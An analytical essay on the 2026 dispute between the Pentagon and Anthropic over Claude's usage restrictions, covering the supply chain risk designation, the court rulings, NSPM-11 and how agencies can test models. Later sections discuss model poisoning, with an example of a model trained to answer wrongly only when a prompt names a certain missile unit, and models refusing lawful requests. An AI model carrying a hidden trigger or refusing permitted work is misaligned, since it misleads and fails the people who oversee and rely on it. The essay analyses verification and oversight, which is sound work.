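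Michael later cited two incidents as signs that the company wanted a say in operations. In a declaration to the court, he said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them in real time when it needed an exception. The second incident came after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January, when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, reports that Michael took this as a reason to doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Amodei had also told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

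Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, Hegseth said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

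Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this wider ban.

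The formal letters designating Anthropic a supply chain risk were dated 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) called this the first such designation of an American company. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close". By then the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. Later that week, the Pentagon's chief information officer told its organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

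### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, which ended differently. It filed two because the Pentagon had used two laws, as the company's appeal brief explained (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
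| Possible source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function, among other acts |
| First order | Blocked the government's measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

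Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The court also traced how the Pentagon's explanation changed. On 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later, he mentioned only the risk of a future update. By the summer, the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

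The appeals court's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), had already identified Anthropic's refusal as what prompted the designation. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The company's lack of a remote off switch didn't matter to the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. The majority also considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant, and found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

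Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny, she read the 2018 law as covering deliberate deception, which excludes a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's record showed it had other threats in mind.

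The majority was right that the lack of an off switch doesn't settle whether updates pose a risk. But every frontier company trains its own new versions, so the same reasoning applies to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, its public criticism and one executive's question set it apart, but they are weak evidence that it would secretly damage its product. A supplier intent on sabotage would have had good reason to sign whatever Hegseth asked for. Anthropic refused openly, which a customer can plan around.

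The appeals court's ruling leaves the designation in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal in the California case (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

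In April, during the litigation, news reports cited by Judge Lin said that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for defensive cyber security. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the reported deployment makes it harder to believe that officials expected sabotage.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its terms reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Amodei runs a competing company, so his remark isn't good evidence of how well the arrangement works. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes a plan to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other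 suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns.

Hegseth's January order is the best clue to the terms of the ChatGPT and Grok contracts. The two products were added to GenAI.mil at the end of August, seven weeks after the deadline for the new contract language. If officials followed the order, both contracts allow any lawful use, and so does Google's.

That phrase permits the department to use the model, but it doesn't ensure that the model will comply. A company can sign the contract and still supply a model that refuses some lawful requests, or insist on running the model on its own servers. Two suppliers with the same contract language could therefore have very different amounts of control. To know how much a company has conceded, an official would have to read the contract, find out who hosts the model, and test which requests the model refuses.

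### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

In June, three months after the designation, the White House set general rules for suppliers in NSPM-11. Under one rule, no company may be able to disable or materially change a system that missions depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule covers what a company is able to do, regardless of what it intends.

A static model on the government's own machines largely satisfies this rule, but a model on a company's servers does not, because the company could still disconnect it even after signing a promise never to do so. The White House allows "contractual clauses or other means", and here the other means would have to include a copy the government can run itself.

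An official can approve an update without knowing what it changes, and even the company may not know every change in the model's behaviour. If the model already refused some tasks when the agency bought it, it is unclear whether those refusals count as preventing use. They block those tasks, but the agency could have discovered them before signing.

Another clause requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts under which the companies work as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons such as an urgent operation or testing, and must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

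The White House did not specify how many incidents make a pattern or give companies a way to contest the finding. The policies in question also cover reliability and respect for civil liberties. Read literally, the clause could apply to a company that refuses lawful work, but also to one whose models keep failing or one that helps an agency with unlawful surveillance.

The White House also wants agencies to buy from several companies, and blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". A second supplier is probably the most useful protection in the memorandum. If each of two models were unavailable on 1 per cent of days, independently of the other, both would be unavailable on 0.01 per cent. But the second model helps only if staff have already tested it on the same tasks and adapted their instructions to it, which roughly doubles the work of testing. It also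 does not protect agencies from a limit that every supplier imposes.

### Elected officials and the people who trained the model

The government's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and courts can enforce many of them. Anthropic answers to its owners and customers. If every supplier could forbid lawful operations, the military's rules would depend on which company's software an officer was using. The company's staff would also have to decide what counts as mass surveillance in secret cases that they can't examine. An officer with three minutes to respond to an attack would have no time to ask a supplier for an exception. Amodei accepted the general principle, writing that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

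Anthropic's best reply is that a use can be lawful and still be beyond the model's ability. A climbing rope maker should tell customers that its rope holds 500 kilograms, even if they could legally hang 800 from it. Anthropic had trained Claude and studied how it fails, and had concluded that Claude was not ready to choose whom to kill. Permitting "any lawful use" doesn't address that problem, because complying with the law on weapons doesn't make a model more accurate.

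This reply works much better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets is mainly a question of fact that the Pentagon can investigate. The two sides could agree on a test and a maximum error rate, and Anthropic would have little reason to keep the restriction if Claude passed. The objection to surveillance is mostly about what the law ought to allow. Legislators have a better claim than a company to decide that, though Congress has been slow to do so.

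A company can still decline to sell. Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. An orderly departure, like Google's in 2018, would have left military decisions with elected officials without forcing the company to take part. The Pentagon replies that Claude might still reach its systems inside a contractor's product. That is a reasonable concern, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that it was missing from Michael's original memo and that ordinary procurement rules already cover subcontractors.

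The dispute may also make agencies less well informed. In that memo, Michael's reasons for the designation included Anthropic's public statements and its questions about how the military was using Claude. Agencies rely on developers to report weaknesses that government testers have missed, and a company that has watched a competitor lose its contracts after such a disagreement has a reason to say less. In a brief to the court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

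### What an agency can check for itself

Even if a frontier company keeps its training data and parameters to itself, an agency can learn a good deal without them.

In Ramasamy's unrebutted account, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test a new Claude model before it enters service on the Pentagon's systems. They test its security, give it prompts that resemble real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. The Pentagon did not explain in its record why the tests would miss hidden biases.

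The tests are very good at finding open refusals. Suppose testers give the old and new versions the same 500 requests from authorised missions. If the old version refuses 5 and the new one refuses 40, testers can tell without the training data that the company has made the model more restrictive. The agency can then keep the old version while it asks for an explanation.

Staff can also confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the whole file of parameters. Changing even one parameter will almost certainly change the hash. The person who runs the check doesn't need to understand the parameters or have permission to examine them.

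Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. The government's lawyers said they feared "model poisoning", in which a company trains a new version to misbehave in particular circumstances. Suppose a model gives wrong answers only when a prompt names a certain missile unit, and one prompt in 100,000 does so. A test of 3,000 random prompts would have only a 3 per cent chance of including the name, but a platform that handles half a million prompts a day would receive about five such prompts daily. Testers can try names that a saboteur might choose, but they can't try every possible trigger.

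| Question | Access the agency needs | How reliable the answer would be |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model we tested? | The parameter file, unread | Very reliable |
| Can the company reach it? | Control of the network | Reliable |
| Does it refuse more than the last version? | Prompts and answers | Reliable for the tasks tested |
| Did the company train it on our test questions? | Training data | Mostly guesswork without the data |
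| Does it have a hidden harmful behaviour? | Parameters and training data would help | Uncertain even with both |

Full access would not settle the last question, because nobody can yet examine a model's billions of parameters and certify that they contain no such behaviour. The training data is too large for people to read, and a dishonest company could remove the incriminating examples before handing it over. The Pentagon would have the same problem with every frontier company, so excluding one would not solve it.

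An agency can limit the damage by insisting on the right to keep running old versions and by comparing two companies' models on its most important questions. A saboteur at one company would find it hard to make the other company's model give the same wrong answer, although both models might make the same mistake without sabotage.

These precautions take time, and Hegseth's target allows only 30 days. At 200 hours of expert grading per task, testing a new model on 20 important tasks would take 4,000 hours, or about 25 experts working full time for a month. A department without those experts could meet the target by using the new version for ordinary office work and keeping the older, tested version for the 20 tasks. Hegseth did not order staff to remove old versions, but the strategy states that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old".
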